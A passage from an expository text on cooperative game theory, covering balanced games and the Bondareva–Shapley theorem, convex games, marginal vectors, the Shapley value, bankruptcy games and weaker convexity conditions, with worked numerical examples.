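subject to λ(S) ≥ 0, and for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1.

The coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection, so the dual's maximum is the largest weighted sum of coalition values over all balanced collections. In a balanced game, this maximum is at most v(N). By strong duality, it equals the primal's minimum, m, so m ≤ v(N) and the game has a core allocation.

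Each player's weights in the dual must total exactly 1 because payoffs may be negative. *The Core* writes the dual with totals of at most 1, which would let players leave some of their time unused. This makes no difference if every player can earn at least 0 alone, but it gives the wrong answer in games about losses. In *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, Bludov and Musin (2025) give an example where three players lose 10, 15 and 20 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} lose 22, 28 and 32, and all three together lose 35. The allocation (−8, −12, −15) is in the core. If the players could leave all their time unused, the weighted sum would be 0, which is more than −35, so the core would wrongly appear empty. With totals of exactly 1, the largest weighted sum is −41, reached by giving each pair a weight of 1/2. The payoffs (−9, −13, −19) achieve the same total in the primal,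 so the core is nonempty as long as the three players together lose no more than 41.

### Shapley's geometric proof

Bludov and Musin credit Bondareva with the proof by linear programming duality and Shapley with a short proof using convex cones. The convex cone proof can be sketched without linear programming.

Each list of nonnegative weights for the coalitions, including N, determines a point whose coordinates are the total time each player uses and the total amount the coalitions earn. With two players, the point lies in three-dimensional space, with the players' times as horizontal coordinates and the earnings as height. Scaling the weights scales every coordinate by the same factor, and adding two lists of weights adds their coordinates, so the points for all possible lists form a cone with its tip at the origin.

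At the spot on the floor where every player uses exactly one unit of time, the height of the cone is the most that any balanced collection can earn. In a balanced game this height is v(N), since the grand coalition earns v(N) with a weight of 1 and no other combination earns more. The point at height v(N) above this spot is therefore on the upper surface of the cone, so a plane through the tip can touch the cone at that point with no part of the cone above the plane.

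Let xi be the amount by which the plane rises for each unit of player i's time. The plane's height is x(S) above the spot where each member of S uses one unit and everyone else uses none. The cone has a point at height v(S) there, so x(S) ≥ v(S). The plane touches the cone above the spot for N, so x(N) = v(N). The slopes xi are therefore a core allocation.

In the game where two players earn 5 each alone and 20 together, the upper surface of the cone has a ridge where both players use equal time. A plane resting on the ridge can have slopes anywhere from (5, 15) to (15, 5), and each such pair of slopes is a core allocation. If a game is not balanced, the cone rises above v(N) at the point for N, so the slopes of any plane lying over the cone add up to more than v(N), the total the players have to divide.

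Bartl and Pintér (2022) point out in *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* that both proofs rest on the separating hyperplane theorem, which guarantees a flat surface between a closed convex set and any point outside it. With finitely many players, the cone is closed, so the theorem applies.

### Certificates

*LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (Vazirani, 2023) traces the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to Farkas' lemma, which states that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. There is therefore always a short proof that the core is nonempty (an allocation in it) or that it is empty (a weighted list of coalitions).

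When c = 72, the values of the pairs 12, 13 and 23, each weighted by 1/2, add up to 75, so the three firms are 3 short and the core is empty. When c = 80, the firms can start from (35, 25, 15), which adds up to 75, and give the remaining 5 to firm 1. Under the resulting allocation, (40, 25, 15), the pairs receive 65, 55 and 40. Each pair gets at least its value, so the core is nonempty.

A badly chosen list or allocation doesn't settle whether the core is empty. At c = 72, the partition of firms 1 and 2 against firm 3 earns only 60, which is consistent with a nonempty core. The equal split (24, 24, 24) fails, but that doesn't show that every other split fails. A single balanced list worth more than c proves that the core is empty, and a single allocation that no coalition can improve on proves that it is nonempty. By the easier half of the theorem, no game can have both.

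A proof that the core is empty is often much quicker to check than a proof that a given allocation is in the core. The list of weighted coalitions that proves emptiness never needs more coalitions than there are players, for reasons given below. With 20 players, the reader confirms that the weights of the coalitions containing each player add up to 1, then computes one weighted sum of at most 20 values. Confirming directly that an allocation is in the core may require checking more than a million coalitions. Either kind of proof can be hard to find.

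The earlier tests for symmetric games and voting games correspond to particular lists. In a symmetric game with n players, the list consists of all coalitions of some size s, with equal weights that add up to n/s. For five taxi passengers, each of the ten pairs has weight 1/4, so the weighted total for the pairs is 10 × £15/4 = £37.50, compared with £35 for all five together.

In a voting game without a veto player, let k be the number of winning coalitions. Every player is absent from at least one of them and so belongs to at most k − 1. If each winning coalition has a weight of 1/(k − 1), no player uses more than one unit of time, and players can spend any remaining time alone. The weighted sum of the coalitions' values is then at least k/(k − 1), which is more than the grand coalition's value of 1, so the core is empty.

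### Why minimal collections are enough

The definition of a balanced game involves infinitely many inequalities, because some collections can be balanced in many ways. In {1, 2, 3, 12}, for example, the pair 12 can have any weight t between 0 and 1 if the single-player coalitions 1 and 2 each have weight 1 − t and 3 has weight 1. Most of these inequalities are redundant. In this example, the weighted sum is an average of what two partitions earn, with weight t on {3, 12} and 1 − t on {1, 2, 3}, so it cannot exceed v(N) if neither partition earns more than v(N).

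A balanced collection is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. It is enough to check the minimal collections, because any other balanced collection can be broken down into them. If a balanced collection B contains a smaller balanced collection C, we can subtract t times the weights on C from the weights on B, where t is the largest number that leaves no weight negative. At least one coalition then has a weight of 0. t must be less than 1, since otherwise the coalitions in C would use up every player's time and leave none for the other coalitions in B. Each player has 1 − t units of time left, so dividing the remaining weights by 1 − t gives balancing weights on a collection smaller than B.

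The original weights are therefore an average of weights on two smaller balanced collections. Repeating this step eventually leaves only minimal balanced collections. So if the weighted sum of coalition worths is at most v(N) for every minimal balanced collection, it is at most v(N) for every balanced collection.

Minimal collections also have unique weights and at most n members. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove both facts with one argument. Balancing weights solve n equations, one per player. If a collection has more than n coalitions, there are more unknowns than equations, so some change in the weights leaves every player's total the same. If a collection has two different sets of weights, their difference is also such a change. The change must raise some weights and lower others, so we can scale it up until the first weight reaches 0. The coalitions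 that still have positive weight form a smaller balanced collection, so the original was not minimal.

The unique weights are always rational, so any minimal collection can be written as a list, with repetitions, in which every player appears equally often. For {12, 13, 14, 234}, the list is 12, 13, 14, 234, 234, and each player appears three times. The general condition therefore has the same form as the condition on the sum over pairs for three players.

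For three players there are five minimal balanced collections besides {N}, whose condition, v(N) ≤ v(N), is trivial.

| Collection | Weights | Condition | Three-firm game |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1, 1, 1 | v(1) + v(2) + v(3) ≤ v(N) | 0 ≤ c |
| {1, 23} | 1, 1 | v(1) + v(23) ≤ v(N) | 40 ≤ c |
| {2, 13} | 1, 1 | v(2) + v(13) ≤ v(N) | 50 ≤ c |
| {3, 12} | 1, 1 | v(3) + v(12) ≤ v(N) | 60 ≤ c |
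| {12, 13, 23} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | (v(12) + v(13) + v(23))/2 ≤ v(N) | 75 ≤ c |

The first four are partitions, so their conditions hold in every superadditive game. Only the last condition, the one on pair values found earlier, still has to be checked.

Shapley and Shubik note that in superadditive games of any size, it is enough to check the minimal collections in which every two coalitions overlap. If two coalitions have no member in common, their members can transfer the smaller of the two weights to the merged coalition. Everyone still uses the same amount of time, and by superadditivity the total earned does not fall. Every two coalitions in {12, 13, 14, 234} overlap, so superadditivity does not guarantee that collection's condition. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) observes that the number of minimal collections grows very quickly with the number of players.

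### The cone of balanced games

To determine whether some of the inequalities for minimal collections follow from the others, Garcia-Segador and colleagues study the set of all balanced games with a given number of players. A game with n players is a list of 2^n − 1 values, one per coalition, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 2^n − 1 dimensions, which is seven dimensions for three players.

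In this space the balanced games form a cone. A balanced game stays balanced when all its values are multiplied by the same positive number. The sum of two balanced games is also balanced, because adding a core allocation of one to a core allocation of the other gives a core allocation of the sum. The cone is polyhedral, meaning that it has flat sides, because it is defined by finitely many linear inequalities, one for each minimal balanced collection.

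Garcia-Segador and colleagues prove that each minimal collection other than {N} corresponds to exactly one facet, a side with one dimension fewer than the cone. None of the inequalities is therefore redundant, because for each one, some game violates it and satisfies all the rest. In the four-player game with v(N) = 110, for example, the collection {12, 13, 14, 234} earns 120, but no other minimal collection except {N} earns more than 105. Leaving out that one inequality would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the core is nonempty.

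This cone has no single tip because it contains entire straight lines of games in which each player contributes a fixed amount to any coalition they join. Adding firm 1's warehouse to the three-firm game moves the game in the direction of one of these lines, and a fixed loss would move it in the opposite direction.

The same authors also list the cone's extremal rays, the directions from which all balanced games can be built. The list shows that any balanced game can be made by choosing a payoff for each player, valuing every coalition at the sum of its members' payoffs, and then lowering the values of any coalitions except N. The chosen payoffs remain a core allocation. Starting from (40, 25, 15), the pairs are worth 65, 55 and 40 and the single firms 40, 25 and 15. Lowering the values of the first two pairs to 60 and 50 and those of the single firms to 0 produces the three-firm game at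 c = 80.

The balanced games in which v(N) = 1 and no coalition has a negative value form a bounded figure with corners, and each of these games is a weighted average of the games at the corners. At each corner, every coalition is worth either 0 or 1, and at least one player belongs to every coalition worth 1, like a veto player in a vote. The figure has 19 corners for three players and 471 for four.

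Each inequality defines a different facet, so no shorter list of linear inequalities can identify the balanced games among all n-player games. A shorter test has to use additional information about the values, such as superadditivity. Stronger assumptions can guarantee that all the inequalities hold.

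## Convex games

Convexity is the best-known assumption that makes the inequality for every balanced collection hold. A game is convex if

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.

If S and T have no members in common, v(S ∩ T) = v(∅) = 0. Shapley showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that the cores of convex games have an especially regular shape, and published the results in *Cores of convex games* (1971).

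### Contributions that grow with the coalition

The amount that player i adds by joining a coalition S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is i's marginal contribution to S. A game is convex exactly when no player adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever T contains S and i is not in T.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the name "convex" comes from this property. The graph of a convex function gets steeper from left to right, and so does the graph of a coalition's value against its size in a symmetric convex game. The taxi game is not convex, because successive passengers add £5, £10, £5 and £10.

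Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, proves in a few lines that the two definitions agree. Suppose the union-intersection inequality holds, and let T contain S but not i. Apply the inequality to S ∪ {i} and T. Their union is T ∪ {i} and their intersection is S, so

v(T ∪ {i}) + v(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) + v(T),

which rearranges to the condition on marginal contributions.

Now suppose instead that marginal contributions never shrink, and take any two coalitions S and T. Start one group with the members of S ∩ T and another with the members of T. Let the remaining members of S join both groups, one at a time and in the same order. The smaller group grows into S and the larger one into S ∪ T. At every step the larger group contains the smaller, so each newcomer adds at least as much to it. Adding up these contributions gives

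v(S) − v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) − v(T),

which is the union-intersection inequality again.

We only need to compare coalitions that differ by one player, because a larger difference is a chain of such steps. For three players this leaves six inequalities. Three of them require each pair to earn at least as much as its two members earn separately, which is true of the three firms. The other three involve two pairs that share a firm. The pairs that share firm 1 require v(12) + v(13) ≤ v(N) + v(1), or 60 + 50 ≤ c. The pairs that share firm 2 require c ≥ 100, and those that share firm 3 require c ≥ 90. The three-firm game is therefore convex exactly when c ≥ 110. At c = 100 it is not convex, because firm 2 adds 60 when it joins firm 1 alone but only 50 when it joins firms 1 and 3.

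### Beyond superadditivity

For disjoint coalitions, the convexity inequality is the superadditivity inequality, so every convex game is superadditive. The converse fails because superadditivity places no limit on overlapping coalitions. Between c = 60 and c = 110, the three-firm game is superadditive but not convex.

Branzei, Dimitrov and Tijs (2005), in *Convex games, clan games, and their marginal games*, show that a game is convex if and only if all of its marginal games are superadditive. Each marginal game takes one coalition as already formed. Its players are the outsiders, and the value of each group of outsiders is what the group would add to that coalition.

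For example, if firm 1 has already joined, firm 2 would add 60, firm 3 would add 50, and the two together would add c. When c is below 110, firms 2 and 3 are partial substitutes, since each is worth less to firm 1 once the other has joined. Convexity rules out such substitution at every stage as the grand coalition forms. Convexity suits projects in which each new member makes the next more useful, and it fails when members compete for the same role.

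### Paying players as they arrive

Shapley's theorem states that every convex game has a core allocation, and the proof constructs one. Choose any order, let the players join one at a time, and pay each player the amount they add. If the order is 1, 2, ..., n, player k receives

xk = v({1, ..., k}) − v({1, ..., k − 1}).

The resulting payoffs form the marginal vector for that order. They sum to v(N) because the values of the intermediate coalitions cancel, so a marginal vector is always an allocation.

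Take any coalition S and suppose its members join in the same order, but without the players outside S. Their contributions then add up to v(S). In the full order, each member of S joins the same earlier members of S, and possibly some outsiders as well. By convexity, each member adds at least as much in the full order as without the outsiders. Summing over the members of S gives x(S) ≥ v(S). This holds for every coalition, so x is in the core.

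Suppose the three firms are worth 120 together and arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. Firm 1 adds nothing, and firms 2 and 3 add 60 each, so the marginal vector is (0, 60, 60). If firms 2 and 3 arrived without firm 1, firm 2 would add 0 and firm 3 would add 40. Each receives more than this in the full order, so the pair has no reason to leave.

In a convex game, the smaller game among the members of any coalition is also convex, because its inequalities are some of the inequalities of the whole game. A group that breaks away can therefore find a stable division of its own value, so convex games always meet the condition that Perry and Reny placed on their bargaining model, that the game and every smaller game inside it have a core allocation.

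With 20 players, computing a marginal vector requires only 20 coalition values. Testing convexity directly means checking nearly 50 million inequalities, even when we compare only coalitions that differ by one player. The theorem is therefore most useful when something about the problem already guarantees convexity.

### Ichiishi's converse

Ichiishi (1981) proved in *Super-modularity* that only convex games have all their marginal vectors in the core. Mathematicians call a function supermodular if it satisfies the convexity inequality.

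The converse also has a short proof. Suppose every marginal vector is in the core, and take any two coalitions S and T. Let the members of S ∩ T arrive first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T, and finally everyone else. At some point in this order, the players who have arrived are exactly S ∩ T, later exactly S, and later still exactly S ∪ T. The marginal vector x therefore pays each of these coalitions its value, and

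x(T) = x(S ∪ T) − x(S) + x(S ∩ T) = v(S ∪ T) − v(S) + v(S ∩ T).

Since x is in the core, x(T) ≥ v(T), and the convexity inequality follows. This result and Shapley's theorem are together called the Shapley–Ichiishi theorem.

The three firms can arrive in six orders. The last column gives the total at which each marginal vector enters the core.

| Order of arrival | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | In the core from |
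|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | c − 60 | c = 110 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | c − 50 | 50 | c = 110 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | c − 60 | c = 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | c − 40 | 0 | 40 | c = 100 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 50 | c − 50 | 0 | c = 90 |
| 3, 2, 1 | c − 40 | 40 | 0 | c = 90 |

The core is nonempty once c reaches 75, but it contains none of these vectors until c reaches 90. It contains all six only once c reaches 110, when the game becomes convex.

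Establishing convexity does not require checking every order. For any three-player game, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are enough, because together they imply all six inequalities. *Characterizing Convexity of Games using Marginal Vectors* (2003) gives a formula for the smallest number of orders that suffices, and *Convexity and Marginal Vectors* (2002) shows that the share of orders needed approaches zero as the number of players grows. The share shrinks because each inequality between coalitions that differ by one player follows from a single well-chosen order, and the number of orders grows much faster than the number of inequalities. With ten players, there are 11,520 of these inequalities and more than 3.6 million orders, so at most about a third of one percent of the orders is needed.

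### The corners of the core

In a convex game, the corners of the core are exactly the marginal vectors. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that the corners are not known for games in general.

Every marginal vector is a corner of the core because, for each k from 1 to n, the payoffs of the first k players to arrive add up to the value of their coalition. These n equations are independent, so only one list of payoffs satisfies them all.

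Why are there no other corners? Call a coalition tight at a core allocation x if it receives exactly its value. If S and T are tight, then convexity gives

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) = x(S) + x(T) = x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T).

Because x is in the core, S ∪ T and S ∩ T each receive at least their value, so both must also be tight. There is a longest chain of tight coalitions from the empty set to N, each contained in the next. If this chain adds one player at a time, x is the marginal vector for the order in which the players are added.

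Suppose instead that some step of the chain adds two players, i and j, together. If a tight coalition contained only one of them, its unions and intersections with the coalitions in the chain would supply an extra link at that step, and the chain would not be the longest. So every tight coalition contains both players or neither. Moving a small amount from i to j, or the same amount from j to i, then leaves every tight coalition with exactly its value. The other coalitions receive more than their values under x, so they still receive enough after a small change. The allocation x is therefore the midpoint of two other core allocations and cannot be a corner.

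At c = 120, the core of the three-firm game is a hexagon with one corner for each order in which the firms can join. Each firm's ceiling cuts one corner off the triangle of individually rational allocations, and the three cut-off pieces do not touch. At c = 110, the pieces for firms 2 and 3 just touch, and the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 give the same marginal vector, (0, 60, 50). At c = 100, those two pieces overlap, and the core has a corner at (10, 50, 40) that is not a marginal vector.

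That corner does lie on the line between two marginal vectors, (0, 60, 40) and (60, 0, 40). Robert Weber proved in 1988 that in every game, each core allocation is a weighted average of the marginal vectors. The set of all such averages is called the Weber set, and *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) explains that it equals the core exactly when the game is convex.

Knowing the corners also makes it easy to find the best core allocation for a given purpose. According to *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009), the results of Shapley and of Jack Edmonds, who studied similar shapes in optimisation, imply that any linear objective reaches its maximum and minimum over the core at marginal vectors. A coalition S receives the least, exactly v(S), when its members arrive first, and the most when they arrive last. A single player's payoff in the core of a convex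 game can therefore take any value from what the player earns alone to what the player adds by joining last.

### The Shapley value

A marginal vector treats players according to an arbitrary order. In the three-firm game at c = 120, for instance, firm 1 receives nothing if it comes first and 80 if it comes last. The Shapley value removes this arbitrariness by averaging the marginal vectors over all n! orders. Player i receives

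the sum, over all S not containing i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S are exactly the players who arrive before i, since they can arrive in s! orders and the players after i in (n − s − 1)! orders.

In a convex game, every marginal vector is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these vectors over all orders of the players, and an average of core allocations is also a core allocation, so the Shapley value is in the core. It is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, with each corner counted once for every order that produces it.

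Averaging the columns of the three-firm table gives a Shapley value of

(c/3 + 5, c/3, c/3 − 5).

The Shapley value is in the core only if it gives firms 1, 2 and 3 at most c − 40, c − 50 and c − 60, respectively. Firm 1's payoff meets this condition when c is at least 67.5, firm 2's when c is at least 75, and firm 3's when c is at least 82.5. The Shapley value therefore enters the core at c = 82.5, well before the game becomes convex and before any marginal vector is in the core.

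When c is between 75 and 82.5, the core is nonempty but the Shapley value lies outside it. At c = 78, the Shapley value is (31, 26, 21). Firms 1 and 2 together receive 57, but they can earn 60 without firm 3. Firm 3 adds only 18 when it joins last, but it receives 21 because its Shapley payoff also depends on what it adds to firm 1 or firm 2 alone.

If a game is not superadditive, the Shapley value can give players less than they earn alone. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design firm and a manufacturer with incompatible technical standards. The two lose 3 if they work together without a systems integrator, but with one, the three firms earn a total of 1. Every other coalition earns 0. The Shapley value gives the design firm and the manufacturer −1/6 each and the integrator 4/3, so the first two would do better alone. The core is still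 nonempty, and one allocation in it gives 1 to the manufacturer and 0 to the others.

### When the core is a stable set

In a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set, no member dominates another, and some member dominates each individually rational allocation outside the set. Grabisch and Sudhölter note that a game can have infinitely many stable sets, that William Lucas found a game with none in 1968, and that there is no known algorithm for finding them. Aumann complained in 1987 that there was "no theory, no tools, certainly no algorithms".

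Convex games avoid these difficulties because their only stable set is the core. No core allocation can dominate another, so it remains to show that every individually rational allocation y outside the core is dominated by one inside. Divide each coalition's shortfall, v(S) − y(S), by its number of members, and let S be a coalition for which the result is largest. Since y is outside the core, this largest figure is positive. Build a new allocation z as follows:

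- Each member of S receives their payoff under y plus an equal share of the shortfall, so that z(S) = v(S).
- The other players join S one at a time, and each receives what they add.

Every member of S gains, and v(S) covers the payments to S, so z dominates y. z is in the core if every coalition T receives at least v(T). The members of T in S together receive at least v(S ∩ T), because no coalition has a larger shortfall per head than S, and the new payments add that amount to each of them. By convexity, the members of T outside S together receive at least v(T) − v(S ∩ T), the amount they would add by joining S ∩ T in the same order. The members of T therefore receive at least v(T) in total.

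At c = 120, for example, the allocation (20, 35, 65) gives firms 1 and 2 a total of 55, which is 5 less than they can earn together. The construction gives each of them another 2.5 and pays firm 3 the 60 it adds by joining last. The result, (22.5, 37.5, 60), is in the core.

The core of a convex game is its only stable set. Every stable set contains the whole core. If one also contained an allocation outside the core, some core allocation would dominate that allocation, so the set would not be stable.

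In the three-firm game, the core becomes stable when the total c reaches 110, which is also when the game becomes convex. Donald Gillies observed that if a core is stable, each player receives no more than their solo earnings in at least one core allocation. Firm 1 earns nothing alone, but when c is between 75 and 110 it receives at least 110 − c in every core allocation, so the core cannot be stable until c = 110. Larger games can have a stable core without being convex, and Grabisch and Sudhölter give a test that determines in finitely many steps whether a game's core is stable.

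### Dividing a bankrupt estate

Bankruptcy provides a large family of convex games. Creditors have claims that add up to more than an estate can pay, and they must divide what there is. Estévez-Fernández, Borm and Fiestras-Janeiro (2014), in *Nontransferable Utility Bankruptcy Games*, credit Barry O'Neill with turning this problem into a game in 1982 and proving that the game is convex. The value of a coalition is whatever remains after the creditors outside it have received their claims in full, or 0 if nothing remains:

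v(S) = max(0, estate − total claims of the players outside S).

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, interpret this as the amount a coalition can get without going to court. They discuss an ancient case in which three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 200, the coalition values are as follows.

| Coalition | Claims of the creditors outside it | Value |
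|---|---|---|
| Creditor 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Creditor 2 | 400 | 0 |
| Creditor 3 | 300 | 0 |
| Creditors 1 and 2 | 300 | 0 |
| Creditors 1 and 3 | 200 | 0 |
| Creditors 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 0 | 200 |

Each pair earns at least as much as its members earn in total on their own. The values of any two pairs add up to at most 100, while the grand coalition earns 200. All six inequalities therefore hold, so the game is convex.

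The same is true for any estate and any claims. The creditors here claim 600 in total, 400 more than the estate contains, and a coalition's value is the amount by which its combined claims exceed 400. A creditor who joins a coalition adds nothing if the combined claims stay below 400, the full claim if they were already above 400, and otherwise only the part above 400. A larger coalition's claims total at least as much as those of any smaller coalition inside it, so a new creditor adds at least as much to the larger coalition as to the smaller one.

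The six marginal vectors are:

| Order of arrival | Creditor 1 | Creditor 2 | Creditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These payments are what the creditors would receive if they collected in reverse order. The last creditor takes as much of their claim as the estate can cover, then the second-to-last does the same with what is left, and so on until the money runs out. In the order 3, 2, 1, creditor 1 takes 100, creditor 2 takes the remaining 100 and creditor 3 gets nothing.

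The table contains four different vectors, so the core has four corners. The core consists of every division of the 200 in which nobody receives less than 0 or more than their claim. The same is true of all bankruptcy games, because if the creditors outside a coalition receive at most their claims, the coalition receives at least what would remain after paying those claims in full, which is all that the core requires.

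The core therefore excludes only divisions that few people would propose. It contains the Talmud's division, (50, 75, 75), the division proportional to the claims, about (33, 67, 100), and the Shapley value, about (33, 83, 83). The Shapley value treats creditors 2 and 3 alike because each claims at least the whole estate, and any claim beyond that does not affect the coalition values.

When c is at least 110, the three-firm game is a bankruptcy game in which the estate is c and each firm claims its ceiling. At c = 120, the claims are 80, 70 and 60. Firm 3's claim leaves 120 − 60 = 60 for firms 1 and 2, which is the correct value for that pair. The formula also gives the correct values for the other coalitions. At c = 100, the claims would be 60, 50 and 40, and the formula would give firm 1 alone 10 instead of the correct 0. Estévez-Fernández and colleagues cite a general result that bankruptcy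 games are essentially the only convex games whose cores are determined entirely by a minimum and a maximum for each player. Any other such game differs from a bankruptcy game only by a rescaling of all values and fixed payments to individual players.

### Games that have a core without being convex

Convexity is sufficient for a nonempty core but not necessary. The three firms have a core allocation once the total c reaches 75, but their game is convex only once c reaches 110. There is a gap like this in every three-player game where single players earn 0 and at least two pairs earn a positive amount. In these games, a core allocation exists once c is at least the value of the best pair and at least half the sum of the pair values, here 60 and 75. Convexity requires c to be at least the sum of the two highest pair values, here 110, which is always larger than both of those thresholds.

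A voting game is convex only if it is a unanimity game. If S and T both win, convexity implies v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ 2, so their intersection must also win. The players who belong to every winning coalition can therefore win by themselves. The game with shareholders holding 50, 30 and 20 votes, who need more than 50 to win, is not convex because only the largest shareholder has a veto, and that shareholder cannot win alone. The game still has the core allocation (1, 0, 0). Its Shapley value, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), is outside the core because it gives the smaller shareholders a positive share for completing a majority, even though either can replace the other.

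With four taxi passengers, by contrast, the Shapley value is the only core allocation. Each pair can gain £15 and the whole group gains £30, so every passenger must receive £7.50. The game is not convex, and no order of arrival produces this division. In every order, the first and third passengers to arrive receive £5 each, a total of £10, but they could gain £15 by sharing a taxi.

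## Conditions weaker than convexity

The four taxi passengers have a core allocation that no order of arrival produces, whereas in a convex game every order produces a core allocation. Some games fall between these two cases because they meet only part of the convexity requirement. Some weaker conditions still guarantee that at least one marginal vector, or the Shapley value, is in the core. Another allows the core to be empty but makes it easy to check whether it is.

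### One suitable order

A single marginal vector in the core is enough to make it nonempty, so it may be enough to require convexity along a single order. Granot and Huberman (1982), in *The Relationship Between Convex and Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games*, introduced a condition of this kind, permutational convexity. Number the players by order of arrival and write [k] for the first k of them, with [0] for the empty set. A game is permutationally convex if some order satisfies

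v([j] ∪ S) − v([j]) ≤ v([k] ∪ S) − v([k]) whenever j ≤ k and S contains none of the first k players.

A group that has not yet arrived must add at least as much value by joining later as by joining earlier. Convexity requires this for any two coalitions with one inside the other, but this condition requires it only for the coalitions that form along one order.

The marginal vector x for that order is in the core. For any coalition T, let a be its first member to arrive. By the condition, T would add at least v(T) if it joined the players who arrive before a. Player a contributes xa of what T adds, and the other members contribute the rest. By the condition again, those others would add at least as much if they instead joined all the players who arrive before b, the next member of T, and b would contribute exactly xb of that. Repeating this step for the remaining members gives x(T) ≥ v(T).

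Convex games satisfy the condition in every order. Granot and Huberman proved that minimum cost spanning tree games satisfy it too. In these games, users share the cost of the cheapest network that links them to a source, as the two houses did with the power plant.

Suppose firm 3 arrives first in the three-firm game, followed by firm 1. Firm 2 would add 40 to firm 3 alone and c − 50 to firms 1 and 3, so the condition requires c ≥ 90. Orders that start with firm 2 require c ≥ 100, and those that start with firm 1 require c ≥ 110. Starting with firm 3 sets the lowest bound on c because the most valuable pair, firms 1 and 2, then never forms on its own.

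Alidaee (1991), in *A note on the permutationally convex games*, showed that a game can have a marginal vector in its core without being permutationally convex. In an example adapted from Bando and colleagues, there are two rival contractors and a client. The client and either contractor earn 2 together, as do all three. The contractors lose 2 if they work together without the client, and everyone earns 0 alone. If the client arrives between the two contractors, the marginal vector gives the client 2 and the contractors 0, which is the only core allocation. But no order is permutationally convex, because once one contractor has joined, the other's contribution falls from 2 to 0 if the client is already there, and from 0 to −2 if not.

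### Contributions that rise on average

Average convexity allows some players to add less to a larger coalition if others make up for it. A game is average convex if, for every coalition S and every coalition T that contains S,

the sum over i in S of [v(S) − v(S∖{i})] ≤ the sum over i in S of [v(T) − v(T∖{i})].

Iñarra and Usategui (1993), in *The Shapley Value and Average Convex Games*, introduced average convexity and proved that the Shapley value of an average convex game is in the core. Sprumont had independently proved the same result in 1990, using the name "quasiconvex".

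*Average Convexity in Communication Situations* (Slikker, 1998) gives a four-player game that is average convex but not convex. Single players and the pairs 12, 13 and 24 earn 0, the other three pairs earn 6, any three players earn 9, and all four earn 16. The game is not convex because player 2 adds 6 by joining player 3 but only 3 by joining players 3 and 4. When player 4 joins players 2 and 3, however, player 3's contribution rises from 6 to 9, offsetting the fall in player 2's. The game is average convex because the sum of the original members' contributions never falls when a coalition grows.

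For the three firms, the condition is hardest to meet when it compares what firms 1 and 2 add to their pair with what they add to the grand coalition. In the pair, each adds 60, for a total of 120. In the grand coalition, they add c − 40 and c − 50, so the condition requires 2c − 90 ≥ 120, or c ≥ 105.

*Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (Skoda and Venel, 2022) proves the result by induction for a version of the Shapley value that can weight players unequally. With equal weights, each of the n players is equally likely to arrive last. A player i who arrives last receives v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and the others receive their Shapley payoffs from the game without i. Assume the result holds for games with one player fewer, and take a coalition S.

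If an outsider comes last, S receives at least v(S). If a member i of S comes last, the other members receive at least v(S∖{i}), and i receives v(N) − v(N∖{i}). By average convexity, the sum of these last contributions over the members of S is at least the sum of v(S) − v(S∖{i}). Averaged over the choice of i, S therefore also receives at least v(S).

Slikker notes that every subgame of an average convex game is also average convex, so each subgame's Shapley value lies in that subgame's core. Sprumont proved that if each coalition that might form gives its members their Shapley payoffs, no member loses when the coalition grows. Existing members then have no reason to keep newcomers out, which the core alone does not ensure.

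### At most one violation for each coalition

A game is 2/3-convex if, among any three different coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the convexity inequality. Equivalently, each coalition belongs to at most one pair that violates the inequality, since two violating pairs that share a coalition involve only three coalitions.

The three-firm game is 2/3-convex when c is at least 100. When c is between 100 and 110, convexity fails only between the pairs 12 and 13. When c is below 100, it also fails between the pairs 12 and 23.

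In November 2026, Bando and colleagues proved that every 2/3-convex game has a marginal vector in its core. Their proof relies on a result in Mizutani (2024), *A Polynomial Algorithm for Minimizing k-Distant Submodular Functions*, that in such a game, a violation can occur only between two coalitions that differ by swapping one player for another. Suppose instead that S and T violate convexity and S has at least two members outside T. Let i be one of them. The inequality for S and T is the sum of two others:

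- the inequality for (S ∩ T) ∪ {i} and T
- the inequality for S and T ∪ {i}

One of these must fail as well, so either T or S takes part in a second violation, which 2/3-convexity forbids.

When violations are confined to swaps, a marginal vector is in the core exactly when no player would add more by moving one place forward in the order. At c = 105, the order 1, 2, 3 fails this test because firm 3 adds 45 by arriving last but would add 50 if it moved ahead of firm 2. The order 2, 1, 3 passes because firm 3 would add only 40 if it moved ahead of firm 1, and firm 1 would add nothing if it moved ahead of firm 2.

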